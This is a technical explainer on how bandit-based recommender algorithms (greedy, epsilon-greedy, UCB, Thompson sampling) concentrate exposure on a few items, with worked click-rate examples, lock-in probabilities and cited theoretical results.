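# Winner-takes-all exposure in bandit-driven recommendation: why learning algorithms concentrate attention on a few items

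## Recommendation as a learning problem, and what winner-takes-all means

A recommender system decides which items, such as products, songs or news articles, to show each user. Many of these systems learn while they operate, by recording whether users respond to an item and using that record to choose what to show next. Statisticians study this kind of learning as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out at different rates. The problem goes back to William Thompson's 1933 work on medical trials, where a doctor wants to find the better treatment while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. In a recommender, the treatments correspond to items, which bandit theory calls arms, and the patients correspond to impressions, which are single showings of one item to one user.

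A bandit algorithm allocates impressions among items, and it can give nearly all of them to a single item. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, call this a winner-takes-all allocation and argue that it is unfair to the sellers, artists and writers whose items are rarely shown. Such an allocation can arise in two different ways, and distinguishing them requires a little formalism.

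We use one small example throughout. Item A has a click rate of 5%, meaning that a user who sees it clicks with probability 0.05, and item B has a click rate of 4%. The system has one million impressions to allocate between them and starts without access to either rate.

### The loop and its blind spot

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the standard model, which runs in rounds. In each round, a user arrives, the algorithm picks one item to show, and the user either clicks or does not. The algorithm then updates its record for that item. The model assumes that each item has a fixed click rate and that one user's response does not affect the next user's.

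Suppose A has drawn 3 clicks from 50 impressions, which gives an estimated click rate of 6%. If the system shows A once more and the user does not click, the estimate drops to 3 in 51, or 5.9%. The estimate for B stays the same, because nobody saw B. Slivkins calls this bandit feedback and contrasts it with the position of an investor, who buys one stock but can still see how every other stock did that day. A news site cannot see whether a visitor who ignored one headline would have clicked on another.

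The algorithm's choices therefore determine its data. An item that looks poor gets few impressions, so the algorithm collects little data that could correct a mistaken estimate. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes how gathering informative data and earning high reward become competing goals. Exploration means showing an item partly to learn about it, while exploitation means showing the item with the best record.

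### Regret

Theorists score a bandit algorithm by its regret, the number of responses it loses compared with always showing the best item. Over T rounds,

R(T) = m × T − Σ pₜ

where m is the highest click rate on offer, pₜ is the true click rate of the item shown in round t, and the sum runs over all T rounds. In the example, showing A every time would bring 50,000 clicks on average. An even split brings 25,000 from A and 20,000 from B, so its regret is 5,000.

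An item's gap is the difference between its click rate and the best item's. B's gap is one percentage point, so each impression given to B loses 0.01 of a click on average. With two items, regret is therefore 0.01 times the number of impressions B receives. Theorists count an algorithm as successful when its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the loss per impression shrinks towards zero. With a fixed gap, this happens only if B's share of the impressions also shrinks towards zero.

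### Four selection rules

Greedy learning always shows the item with the highest estimated click rate so far and never deliberately tries another. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives the standard objection that the best item can do badly on its first showing and never get another. If A is the better item but only B gets a click on its first showing, B's estimate will stay above zero and A's will stay at zero, so greedy learning will never show A again.

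Epsilon-greedy picks an item at random with a fixed probability ε and otherwise picks the current leader. *Explore, Exploit, and Explain*, a set of slides about Spotify's home page by McInerney, Lacker and colleagues (2018), gives the leader's probability of being shown among K items as (1 − ε) + ε/K, and every other item's as ε/K. With two items and ε at 10%, the leader receives 95% of impressions and the other item 5%. Once A leads securely, B still gets about 50,000 impressions in a million, which produce 500 fewer clicks than if A had been shown instead. A hopeless item gets as many random trials as a promising one. Slivkins also describes a version in which ε falls roughly in proportion to one over the cube root of the number of rounds.

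The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) directs its trials at whatever is uncertain. It shows the item with the highest value of

estimated click rate + √(2 ln T / n)

where n is the number of times the system has shown that item. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as impressions accumulate. Say that in a run of one million rounds A has had 40,000 impressions and an estimate of 5%, and B has had 10,000 and an estimate of 4%. A's bonus comes to 2.6 percentage points and B's to 5.3. B scores 9.3% against A's 7.6%, so B goes on the page next, although its record is worse. That bonus is the cautious one from the theory. Practitioners usually replace it with a constant divided by √n and tune the constant on past data.

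Thompson sampling handles uncertainty by randomizing its choices. *Bandits for Recommender Systems* (Yan, 2022) describes the usual form for clicks, in which the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each item's possible click rates (a Beta distribution, which narrows as clicks and non-clicks come in). Each round, it draws one value from each item's distribution and shows the item with the highest draw. Suppose items A and B both start with a flat distribution. After 100 impressions each, with 5 clicks for A and 4 for B, the two distributions overlap so much that B has the higher draw more than a third of the time. After 10,000 impressions each, with 500 clicks for A and 400 for B, B has the higher draw about once in 3,000 rounds. Yan also notes that when responses arrive in batches, UCB repeats the same choice until the next batch, while Thompson sampling keeps varying what it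 shows.

### Bandits in service

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) described the best-known early application, a news recommender for the Today Module, in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. The module was the most prominent panel on the Yahoo! front page. Human editors refreshed a pool of articles every hour, and the panel gave one article the main position, with a large picture and a summary. Each article was an arm and a click was the reward. Their algorithm, LinUCB, was a contextual bandit, meaning it used information about the user and the article and could show different people different articles. It drew 12.5% more clicks than an epsilon-greedy rule that treated all users alike.

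That figure comes from a replay of old traffic, not a live launch, and the method illustrates bandit feedback. In May 2009 Yahoo! had shown randomly chosen articles to a random subset of its visitors. Li and colleagues went through about 36 million of these events in order. When the algorithm under test picked the article the visitor had seen, they counted the event and let the algorithm learn from it. When it picked a different article, they discarded the event because no one could know how the visitor would have responded.

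In the same experiment, Li and colleagues also ran a rule that used hindsight to always show the available article with the highest overall click rate. It got 1.615 times the click rate of random selection. The plain epsilon-greedy and UCB rules both reached about 1.6 times when they always showed the article they had learned to rate highest. To come that close, they must have mostly shown articles at or near the top, although clicks are only indirect evidence of exposure. Editors kept changing the pool, so no article could stay on top for long.

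Li and colleagues also envisioned greedy service on learned estimates. A small "learning bucket" of traffic would run the bandit, and everyone else would see the article with the highest current estimate.

In *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025) describe a system that has run on Spotify's Home page since March 2025. It is epsilon-greedy, with ε at 1.5%. Its arms are mixes of music and podcasts, not songs, and it picks the mix most likely to get a given user to play something at a given time of day. A mix that wins takes exposure from other mixes, so we can infer little about any single artist's exposure. *Carousel Personalization in Music Streaming Apps with Contextual Bandits* (2020) reports bandits at Deezer, another streaming service, that chose among 862 playlists, first in simulation and then in a live test. Retailers also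 use bandits. In *Designing for the Next Click* (2026), LinUCB ordered the rows of suggestions on a busy product page for almost two weeks.

The word "bandit" in a paper's title is a poor guide to how much a system explores. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) developed a version of Thompson sampling for new podcasts on Spotify and proved results about it. The version they tested on live users ranked shows by estimated score, with no purposeful exploration, because exploration "was not a priority for our test partners". Given that test, the 1.5% at Spotify's Home page and the greedy bucket at Yahoo!, a typical live system seems to be mostly greedy, with a small amount of exploration.

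### Measuring concentration

An item's exposure share is the fraction of all impressions it receives. If A gets 900,000 of the million impressions and B gets 100,000, their shares are 0.9 and 0.1.

The top item's share is the largest of these numbers, here 0.9. It is easy to grasp but ignores everything below first place. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure market concentration, is the sum of the squared shares, here 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. It equals the chance that two impressions drawn at random show the same item, and it ranges from 1/K, when K items share equally, to 1, when one item has everything. The HHI can vary even when the top item's share stays the same. If a leader holds 60% and a single rival has the other 40%, the HHI is 0.52. If nine rivals divide that 40% equally, it is about 0.38.

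For the running example, the measures line up with regret as follows.

| Impressions for A | Impressions for B | Expected clicks | Regret | Top item's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 900,000 | 100,000 | 49,000 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 990,000 | 10,000 | 49,900 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

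### A lucky start or a small edge

In each of the last two rows, one item gets all the impressions, so the concentration measures are the same. But the platform loses a fifth of its clicks if that item is B, and none if it is A. People who complain that an algorithm "picks one winner" may mean either case.

One complaint is that the winner is an item that got lucky early. Small samples are noisy, so a rule that relies on them will promote items for no good reason. McInerney and colleagues give the example of two items that both have a click rate of 10%. After each is shown ten times, their estimated click rates will be identical only 31.3% of the time. In the other 68.7% of cases, a greedy rule will favour one item by chance. On this account, the winner need not be the best item, and the platform might well get a different one if it started again from nothing.

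The other complaint is that a slightly better item gets all the exposure. If A draws one more click per hundred impressions than B, the algorithm correctly learns that A is better and stops showing B. It would do the same if it started again with no data.

The distinction matters because the two causes call for different remedies. More exploration is the natural remedy for a lucky start, since it gives the unlucky item the impressions it needs to correct its record. It gives no lasting help to an item that is truly a little worse, because good exploration only adds evidence that the item is worse.

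Economists had a similar disagreement about human stars decades earlier. In *The Economics of Superstars*, Sherwin Rosen (1981) asked why small differences in talent go with very large differences in income. He argued that listeners do not regard two middling performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and that recordings and broadcasts let the best performer serve an enormous audience at little extra cost, so listeners need not settle for the second best. In *Stardom and talent*, Adler (1985) replied that stars can arise among people of equal talent. People enjoy an art more as they learn about it, and they learn partly by talking to others who follow the same artist. They therefore benefit from following whoever is already popular, and chance may determine who that is at the start.

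The complaint about small edges closely resembles Rosen's account, with the front page playing the role of the broadcast. The lucky start resembles Adler's account less closely. Adler's star becomes more enjoyable to follow because others follow her, so her fans are right to stay. But an item that a greedy algorithm favours by accident doesn't get better by being shown. It stays ahead only because the algorithm has stopped collecting data on its rivals.

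Wang and colleagues argue that exposure can concentrate on one item even when its advantage is small and luck plays no part. They imagine a website that uses an ordinary bandit to promote new albums on its front page. The algorithm finds the album with the highest click rate and keeps displaying it, even if others are almost as good. They attribute this to the conventional goal of maximising the expected total of responses, which is achieved by showing the best item every time. In the running example, expected clicks are 40,000 plus 0.01 for each impression that goes to A, so the total is highest when A gets every impression. This holds however small A's advantage is. If B's click rate were 4.9%, an even split would lose only 500 clicks out of 50,000, or 1%, but maximising expected clicks would still mean never showing B.

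The argument is mathematically hard to dispute for a model with fixed click rates, one slot to fill and the same page for everyone. Wang and colleagues' claim that the algorithm will "quickly" learn which album leads is weaker, because telling near-equal albums apart takes many impressions, and a new album may be old before the algorithm has finished. Their charge of unfairness requires a further assumption, that sellers and artists have a claim to exposure in some proportion to the merit of their items. This is the rule they propose in place of the usual objective. A platform that cares only about clicks would consider the same allocation evidence that the bandit was working as intended.

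## How greedy learning locks onto an early leader

Greedy learning corrects overestimates but not underestimates. If it overrates an item, it shows that item again, and the new responses bring the estimate down towards the true click rate. An underrated item isn't shown as long as another item has a higher estimate, so no new responses come in to correct its own.

### Dropped items look worse than they are

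Suppose a shop gives 1,000 new products 100 trial impressions each, and every product has a true click rate of 5%. The estimated click rates vary by product but average about 5%. The shop then drops every product that drew 3 clicks or fewer and goes on showing the rest. On average it drops 258 products, whose estimates average 2.4%. The 742 survivors start with estimates that average 5.9%, but further impressions bring them down to 5%. The dropped products get no more impressions, so their estimates stay too low. In the long run the average estimate across all 1,000 products is 4.3%, below the true rate of 5%.

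The recorded click rates of dropped items are therefore biased downward, which makes lock-in hard to spot in a platform's own records. The shop sorted identical products by luck, but an analyst who compares them will find that the dropped products did worse than the ones the shop kept, which looks like evidence that it chose well.

### The running example, with one trial and with a hundred

Greedy learning needs an estimate of each item before it can start. If A and B each get one impression, neither gets a click in 91% of cases. Both estimates are then zero, so the system picks between them at random until one gets a click. From then on it always picks that item, because the item's estimate stays above zero while its rival's remains at zero.

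The first item to get a click receives practically all of the remaining million impressions. In each round of random picking, A has a 2.5% chance of being picked and clicked, and B has a 2% chance, so B gets the first click about 44% of the time (2 / 4.5). The rare cases in which an item gets a click on its first impression barely change this figure. The first click takes about 22 impressions on average. Showing B instead of A from then on loses 10,000 clicks, so the average regret is about 4,400 clicks, hardly better than the 5,000 lost by splitting the impressions evenly.

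A longer trial helps only partly. If each item gets 100 impressions before greedy selection begins, A should draw 5 clicks, but it has about a 26% chance of drawing 3 or fewer. Its estimated click rate would then be 3% or less, below B's true rate of 4%. If B leads at that point, the system shows B, and B's estimate moves towards 4%. A's estimate stays fixed while it isn't shown, so A gets another impression only if B performs badly enough for its average to fall to that level.

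Say the trial gave B 5 clicks and A 3. B's average would fall below 3% if its next 67 impressions brought no click at all, which has a 6% chance. It could also get there more slowly, but each further impression makes the average harder to move. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, use an equation from the theory of random walks that adds up all these routes. Let p be the leader's true click rate and c the frozen estimate below it. First find the positive number θ for which

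(1 − p) × e^(θc) + p × e^(−θ(1 − c)) = 1

The leader's head start h is its clicks so far minus c times its impressions so far. The chance that the leader's average ever falls to c is close to e^(−θh). With p at 4% and c at 3%, θ is about 0.63. B's head start is 5 − 3 = 2 clicks, so the chance is about 28%, and in the other 72% of cases B keeps the lead forever. If the trial had given B 4 clicks and A 2, B would have about a 96% chance of never losing the lead.

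### Incomplete learning in economics

The economist Michael Rothschild described this trap in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), long before recommender systems existed. He considered a shop that does not know how well a product would sell at each of two prices and learns only about the price it charges. The shop follows the best plan for an owner who values money today above money later. Unlike a greedy learner, it tries the less promising price whenever the information is worth the cost. Rothschild proved that such a shop eventually settles on one price forever, possibly the less profitable one. Two identical shops in identical markets can end up with different prices.

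Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild's result shows that even a careful learner can lock in, because anyone who discounts the future will at some point judge that trying a doubtful option again would lose more than it could gain. Greedy learning is the extreme case, because it gives no weight to the value of information for later choices and so never tries an option just to learn about it.

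### Why greedy learning settles on one item

Zhou and colleagues prove that, with probability one, greedy learning settles on a single item after a finite time. They assume yes-or-no responses, a fixed set of items, and constant click rates strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof is simple when the click rates differ. If the system kept showing both A and B forever, their estimates would converge to 5% and 4%. Once the estimates were close enough to those values, the system would never show B again.

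More surprisingly, the system also settles on one item when two have exactly the same click rate, say 5%. An item's score, its average click rate so far, changes only while the system is showing it. So when the system returns to an item, that item's score is the same as when the system left it. At that point it was no higher than the score of the item that replaced it. The score at which switches happen can therefore fall over time but never rise. If the system kept switching forever, each item's average would at some point dip below 5% by chance, pushing the switching score below 5%. But both averages would eventually return to 5%, and the switching score would have to rise with them, which is impossible, so the switching must stop.

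Under greedy learning, one of two equally good songs can thus end up with all of the exposure while the other gets none. How exploring algorithms such as UCB and Thompson sampling treat nearly equal items is a separate question.

Zhou and colleagues also identify which item wins. If each item were shown alone forever, its running score would have a lowest point, and greedy learning settles on the item whose lowest point is highest. If the system kept showing any other item, that item's score would eventually fall below every score the winner ever has, and the system would switch to the winner. Greedy learning therefore favours items that never have a bad spell. Early spells matter most, because an average over a few impressions swings more widely than an average over many.

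This rule gives the full odds for the running example. If each item gets 100 trial impressions and the lowest points count from there on, B wins about 28% of the time. The figure differs from the 26% above because it covers more cases: B may also do badly in its trial, and A may do well in its trial and slump afterwards. With 1,000 trial impressions each, B's chance drops to about 5%. The extra 900 impressions for B cost 9 clicks on average, while the expected loss from lock-in falls from about 2,800 clicks to about 500. (With only one trial impression each, both lowest points are usually zero, so the rule leaves a tie and the first click decides.)

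### Starting every item with imaginary clicks

A platform can reduce the risk without adding any random trials. Zhou and colleagues study a version of greedy learning that shows the item with the highest value of

(clicks + α) / (impressions + β)

Here α is a number of imaginary clicks and β a number of imaginary impressions, both the same for every item. They call these pseudo-observations. Their results require α to be at least β times the best click rate, so every item starts with an imaginary click rate at least as high as the best item's real one. An item then has to accumulate real impressions before the system stops recommending it.

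For two items with true rates p₁ and p₂, where p₁ is the higher, their approximation for the chance that the worse item wins is

½ × e^(−2(α − p₁β)(p₁ − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)))

The chance shrinks exponentially as α grows. In the running example, with β at zero, each additional imaginary click cuts B's chance by about a third. Five clicks bring it to 6%, and ten to 0.7%. The formula becomes accurate when there are many pseudo-observations and the gap is small, but it somewhat overstates the risk at click rates this low.

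The drawback is a longer trial for the worse item. With ten imaginary clicks, B's score stays above 5% until it has had about 1,000 impressions, when it has 40 real clicks and 10 imaginary ones. Showing B instead of A for those impressions loses about 10 clicks. A fixed trial of 1,000 impressions loses as many but leaves a 5% chance of picking the wrong winner. The imaginary clicks lower that risk because A has to do worse before the system abandons it. After a fixed trial, B can take the lead if A has drawn 40 clicks in 1,000 impressions instead of the expected 50, whereas with the imaginary clicks A has to fall to about 30.

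Beyond a certain point, adding imaginary clicks increases the total expected loss, because the loss from the trial keeps growing in proportion to α while the remaining risk becomes negligible. For a million impressions, with β still at zero, the formula gives a best choice of about 18 imaginary clicks and a total expected loss of about 21 clicks. This calculation requires knowing both click rates and the number of impressions in advance, so Zhou and colleagues also test versions that estimate the rates as they go.

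They tested these versions against standard algorithms on simulated problems with two or five items. In one set of tests, with two items and click rates drawn evenly between 1% and 99%, average regret after 1,200 rounds was 42.5 for plain greedy learning, 21.4 for a standard UCB rule, 6.0 for Thompson sampling and 4.1 for the tuned greedy rule that knew the number of rounds. After 3,200 rounds, regret was 112 for plain greedy learning and 7.9 for Thompson sampling. Greedy regret had grown almost exactly in proportion to time, as expected if a fixed share of runs had locked onto the wrong item. The tuned rule beat every standard competitor in all 24 settings. The gaps between click rates were mostly far larger than the one-point gap between A and B, so the size of these regrets is a poor guide to results on a page of near-equal products. But the tuned rule is just as greedy once it has its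 imaginary clicks, so its lower regret does show that plain greedy learning fails because it commits too early.

### How slowly the risk falls with a longer trial

The textbook argument against greedy learning, that the best item might draw no clicks in its trial, understates the risk of lock-in. For A, the chance of drawing no clicks is 0.6% with 100 trial impressions and less than one in a billion billion with 1,000. The lock-in odds given above, 28% and 5%, are far higher, so lock-in remains a risk even after a decent trial. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that the textbook argument understates this risk in general.

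Their setting is a website with product reviews. Customers arrive one at a time, read the whole record of earlier purchases, and buy whichever of two products has the better average. Nobody runs an algorithm, but together the customers carry out greedy learning. The failure they study is severe: after the initial trial, no customer ever buys the better product. If each product starts with N₀ reviews, the probability of this failure is at least

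(constant) × (1/√N₀) × e^(−(constant) × N₀ × gap²)

When the gap is small compared with 1/√N₀, the last factor hardly matters and the risk falls only as 1/√N₀, so making the trial four times as long halves it. The risk starts to fall quickly only once the trial is long enough to distinguish the two products. For A and B, the random error in a click rate shrinks to the size of the gap at about 475 impressions, which is why going from 100 to 1,000 helped so much. The theorem requires true rates bounded away from 0 and 1, and its constants depend on how far. It also requires a minimum number of initial reviews, though the paper has a weaker result for smaller trials.

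Banihashem and colleagues then let customers judge each product by any number within √(η/n) of its average, where n is the number of reviews and η is a fixed constant. This covers optimists, pessimists, people who give recent reviews more weight, and people who choose partly at random. The failure probability is still at least e^(−(constant) × η), however many customers arrive. For pessimists, the risk is of the same order as for customers who go by the average.

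The result applies directly to recommender systems because practitioners usually simplify the UCB bonus to a constant divided by √n, which has exactly this form. The simplified rule can therefore lock onto the wrong item and lose clicks in proportion to time. The full UCB bonus avoids this because it grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A larger constant makes lock-in exponentially rarer but does not restore the guarantee that the full bonus provides, although a platform that stops after a few million impressions may never notice the difference.

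A more encouraging theorem in the same paper shows that if even a small, constant fraction of customers are optimistic enough to act as UCB would, the whole population learns at close to the best possible rate. The optimists keep buying the neglected product until its record is reliable, and everyone else then follows that record. This supports the small "learning bucket" that Li and colleagues had in mind for Yahoo!, provided that the greedy majority sees the explorers' data.

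Banihashem and colleagues also have a result for systems that start with predictions instead of trial data, such as an estimate of each new item's click rate based on its description. Suppose the system expects A to get 5% and B to get 4%, the true rates follow the distribution it assumes, and it always shows the item with the higher expected rate. Then the probability that it never shows B is at least the difference between the two expectations, here 1%, and may be far higher. The bound has no unspecified constants and holds even if the system assumes that the two items' rates are related. Some of the items that are never shown will be the better ones.

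A shopper who will make several purchases in one visit has a reason to test an unfamiliar product early. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, model this by letting each user make a fixed number of choices in a row and plan them as well as possible. Users do explore a little for their own benefit, but learning failures still happen with positive probability for every fixed length of visit, and the average loss still grows in proportion to time. Once a product's record is bad enough, trying it is not worthwhile for anyone who will make only a few more choices. The proof covers two products, beliefs about their quality that follow Beta distributions (commonly used in Thompson sampling), and a small penalty for each choice, and it assumes that every user sees the full history. Without the penalty, users might test products at no loss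 to themselves, and the result would need a different argument.

### When data about one item reveals another

So far, a click on A has carried no information about B. Real catalogues have structure that links items. Songs by one artist resemble each other, and a model can predict a product's appeal from its price and category. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies exactly which structures allow greedy learning to succeed.

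Their central concept is a decoy, a false account of the click rates that makes an inferior item look like the best one but gives that item its correct rate. Suppose the system correctly estimates B's click rate at 4% but underestimates A's at 3%. It will show only B, and the responses will fit its estimate for B, so it will never correct its estimate for A.

Now suppose the system starts with the information that the two click rates add up to 9%. If it shows B for long enough, its estimate of B's click rate settles near 4%, which implies about 5% for A, so it switches to A. Such a problem has no decoy, and Slivkins and colleagues call it self-identifiable, meaning that an inferior item's click rate is always enough to reveal that the item is inferior.

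They prove that if a problem is self-identifiable, the regret of greedy learning grows more slowly than time whatever the initial data. If it is not, greedy learning that starts with one sample of each item has a positive probability of showing the decoy item for ever. The full result covers structures with finitely many possible accounts of the click rates, and a partial version covers infinitely many. The probability of lock-in may be very small, and the proof gives only a loose lower bound for it, so the theorem is more useful for determining whether lock-in can happen than for estimating how often it does.

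The common structures help greedy learning surprisingly little. When one page serves all users, it fails on almost all problems in which the click rate is a linear function of an item's features, and on almost all problems in which the system knows only that similar items have similar click rates. In the second case, the system cannot infer from the items it has tested that a very different, untested item is better.

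Slivkins and colleagues also note that on a self-identifiable problem, any algorithm succeeds as long as it stops showing an item once its data show with confidence both the item's click rate and that the item is inferior. Greedy learning does well there because the problem is easy, and an exploring algorithm would do well too.

### The case for greedy learning

The failures above concern long runs, few items, and users who all see the same page. Many recommenders have short runs, thousands of items, or very different users, and each of these conditions weakens the case against greedy learning.

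A wrong choice can do little damage in a short run. Zhou and colleagues derive a number of rounds below which adding pseudo-observations cannot improve their upper bound on regret, so by that measure plain greedy learning is the best member of their family. For A and B, starting with no pseudo-observations, this threshold is about 475 impressions. Even if B got all of them, the loss would be under 5 clicks. A news story with a few hundred readers stays below the threshold, while a story on a busy front page passes it within minutes. The calculation counts only the platform's clicks, however. The losing item in a short run still gets almost no exposure, and if this happens with every new batch of items, many creators will go largely unseen.

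A large number of good items helps for another reason. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, study problems in which the number of items is at least the square root of the number of rounds, so at least 1,000 items for a million impressions. Greedy learning tries each item once and then follows the leader. It abandons many good items after a bad start, but with so many candidates, at least one near-best item will probably start well, and greedy learning settles on that one. UCB and Thompson sampling keep showing inferior items that greedy learning has already discarded. In simulations with many items, greedy learning had lower regret than either, and its regret was lower still when it used only a random subset of the items, chosen at the start.

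The theory depends on there being enough items near the top. Bayati and colleagues assume that the share of items within any small distance of the best possible rate is proportional to that distance, as it is when rates are spread evenly over a range. For yes-or-no responses, the regret of greedy learning then grows no faster than the larger of k and T/k, apart from logarithmic factors, where k is the number of items and T the number of rounds. With 1,000 items and a million rounds, both quantities equal 1,000, and no algorithm can do much better. This bound relies on items with success rates close to 100%, which can go a long time without a failure, and few pages have anything like that. For responses in general, the guarantee is much weaker. The limit is the larger of k and T/√k, which is about 32,000 in the same example, though regret still grows more slowly than time.

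With many items, exposure can be just as concentrated even when regret is low. Banihashem and colleagues extended their 2023 theorem to more than two items and found that close rivals raise its lower limit on the chance that customers never choose the best item. With a thousand near-equal songs, greedy learning is very likely to miss the best one but will lose few clicks by doing so. The platform therefore has little reason to care which song wins, even though the outcome for the artists depends largely on luck in the first few impressions.

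The third favourable condition is variety among users. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, consider a contextual bandit with two items, in which each item's expected response is a weighted sum of the user's characteristics. The system estimates the weights and shows each user the item with the higher predicted response. If the system underrates item A but users vary enough, A will still have the higher prediction for some of them. Those users will see A, and their responses will correct the weights. The system therefore keeps showing both items without needing deliberate trials.

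Bastani and colleagues prove that with two items, greedy regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, the best possible rate, if certain conditions hold. The main one is covariate diversity. The system's current estimates of the weights divide users into those who will see one item and those who will see the other. Covariate diversity requires that, whatever those estimates are, the users on each side vary in every characteristic by at least some fixed amount. The theorem also assumes that characteristics and weights stay within limits, and that not too many users are almost indifferent between the items. With more than two items, or without covariate diversity, Bastani and colleagues prove only that greedy learning succeeds with some probability.

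The condition requires every characteristic to vary between users, so it excludes models with a constant term for each item's general popularity, which recommendation models usually include. If such a system estimates that B beats A by a wide margin for all users, no user's tastes will be unusual enough to make it recommend A again. Variety among users may therefore fail to rescue an item that the system has misjudged for everyone, although it does rescue items misjudged for only some people.

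Slivkins and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. No decoy exists when responses depend linearly on user characteristics and those characteristics vary enough, which requires only slight random variation in every direction. Decoys can appear if the characteristics leave some direction untested. If the system assumes only that similar users respond similarly to similar items, greedy learning fails on almost all problems, even when it sees each user's characteristics. Greedy learning therefore needs both varied users and a model simple enough that the system can apply what it learns from one group of users to another.

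Greedy learning does better in tests on data than the theory suggests. Bastani and colleagues report that Bietti and colleagues, in a 2018 study, compared contextual bandit algorithms on 524 public datasets and found that greedy learning beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of them. Those datasets cover fields such as medicine, language and sensor readings, and describe each case by its features, so many of them probably supply the variety that the theory requires. They do not come from shops that show every visitor the same few products.

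Since a platform rarely knows whether its users are varied enough, Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm called Greedy-First. It starts greedy and regularly tests whether each item is getting enough varied data for its estimates to converge at the proper rate. If the test fails, it switches to a standard exploring algorithm. Greedy-First matches the long-run guarantees of exploring algorithms without assuming covariate diversity, and when users are varied it usually never explores. The operator can also use the test to see which item lacks data, then either run more trials of it or knowingly drop it.

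## How exploring algorithms divide exposure between near-equal items

Greedy learning can settle on B because it stops collecting data on A. An exploring algorithm still shows A occasionally, so A can recover from a bad start. Say A has received 1 click from its first 100 impressions, while B has a long record at its true click rate of 4%. Thompson sampling, starting from a flat distribution, draws a value above 4% for A about 8% of the time, so A gets roughly one impression in twelve. A's estimated click rate then climbs towards 5%, and the system shows it more often. A bad start matters even less under UCB. In a run of a million rounds, the uncertainty bonus for an item with 100 impressions is 53 percentage points, so a few missing clicks hardly affect its score.

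In the long run, both algorithms give A nearly all the exposure, regardless of how the first few hundred impressions went. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) prove this for UCB in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, and for Thompson sampling it follows from known bounds on its regret. Exploration therefore protects A from losing to a worse item through bad luck, but one item still ends up with nearly all the exposure. B's share of exposure until then depends on the algorithm, the gap and the length of the run.

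### The least exposure a worse item can get

In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that B must get some exposure. Their theorem covers every algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the click rates. In the long run, such an algorithm must show B on average at least about

ln T / KL(q, p)

times, where q is B's click rate and p is A's. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for clicks is

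KL(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

It measures how much evidence an average impression of B provides that B's click rate is q and not p.

Suppose users have clicked on B in 4% of its n impressions. An item with a true click rate of 5% would do that badly with a probability of roughly e^(−n × KL). If B were in fact slightly better than A, dropping it would lose clicks in each of up to T later rounds, so the algorithm must keep the probability of this mistake to about 1/T. Setting e^(−n × KL) equal to 1/T gives the floor, n = ln T / KL.

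For the running example, the divergence is about 0.00113 and the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the floor on B's exposure is about 12,000 impressions, or 1.2% of the million. In a run of a hundred million impressions, the floor rises only to about 16,000, so B's share at the floor falls to 0.016% even though B has not changed.

The theorem applies to very long runs, so over one million impressions it indicates the scale of B's exposure but doesn't guarantee it. It also doesn't cover greedy learning, whose regret grows in proportion to time.

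When responses follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the divergence is gap²/(2σ²) and the floor becomes 2σ² × ln T / gap². Han (2026), in *Thompson Sampling*, proves that the usual normal-distribution version of Thompson sampling shows a worse item almost exactly this many times in a typical run, so this efficient algorithm gives the worse item about as little exposure as the theory permits.

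Because the floor varies with the inverse square of the gap, halving the gap quadruples the floor. If B's click rate were 4.9%, the floor would be 1.3 million impressions of B, more than the whole run of a million. A million impressions are too few to tell such items apart reliably, so the floor has no practical meaning for a run of that length. In a run of a hundred million, the floor would be 1.7% of impressions.

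Epsilon-greedy instead guarantees each item a fixed fraction of impressions. With two items and ε at 1.5%, the setting Spotify reported for its Home page, the trailing item, B, gets 0.75% of impressions. That is 7,500 in a million and 750,000 in a hundred million, and the second figure is about 46 times the Lai-Robbins floor for a run of that length. Showing B 750,000 times loses 7,500 clicks out of five million. The guarantee is weak in a large catalogue because all the items divide the random trials. With 1,000 items, each trailing item gets 15 impressions in a million.

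### How UCB splits exposure between close rivals

Textbook UCB gives B far more than the floor. Kalvit and Zeevi derive the better item's exposure share, λ, from the equation

1/√(1 − λ) − 1/√λ = √(θ/ρ)

UCB's bonus is √(ρ × ln n / impressions of the item), where n is the total number of impressions and ρ is 2 in the standard version. The quantity θ = gap² × n / ln n measures the size of the gap relative to the length of the run.

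The equation follows from the way UCB balances scores. Showing an item lowers its bonus, and UCB always shows the item with the higher score, so the two scores stay almost level. Once the estimates are close to the true rates, this means that

p + √(ρ × ln n / (λn)) = q + √(ρ × ln n / ((1 − λ)n))

Moving both click rates to one side and dividing by √(ρ × ln n / n) gives the formula for λ. With ρ = 2 and A's click rate at 5%, the formula gives the following shares.

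| B's click rate | Total impressions | A's share under UCB | B's share under UCB | Lai-Robbins floor for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 1 million | 89% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 4.0% | 100 million | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.016% |
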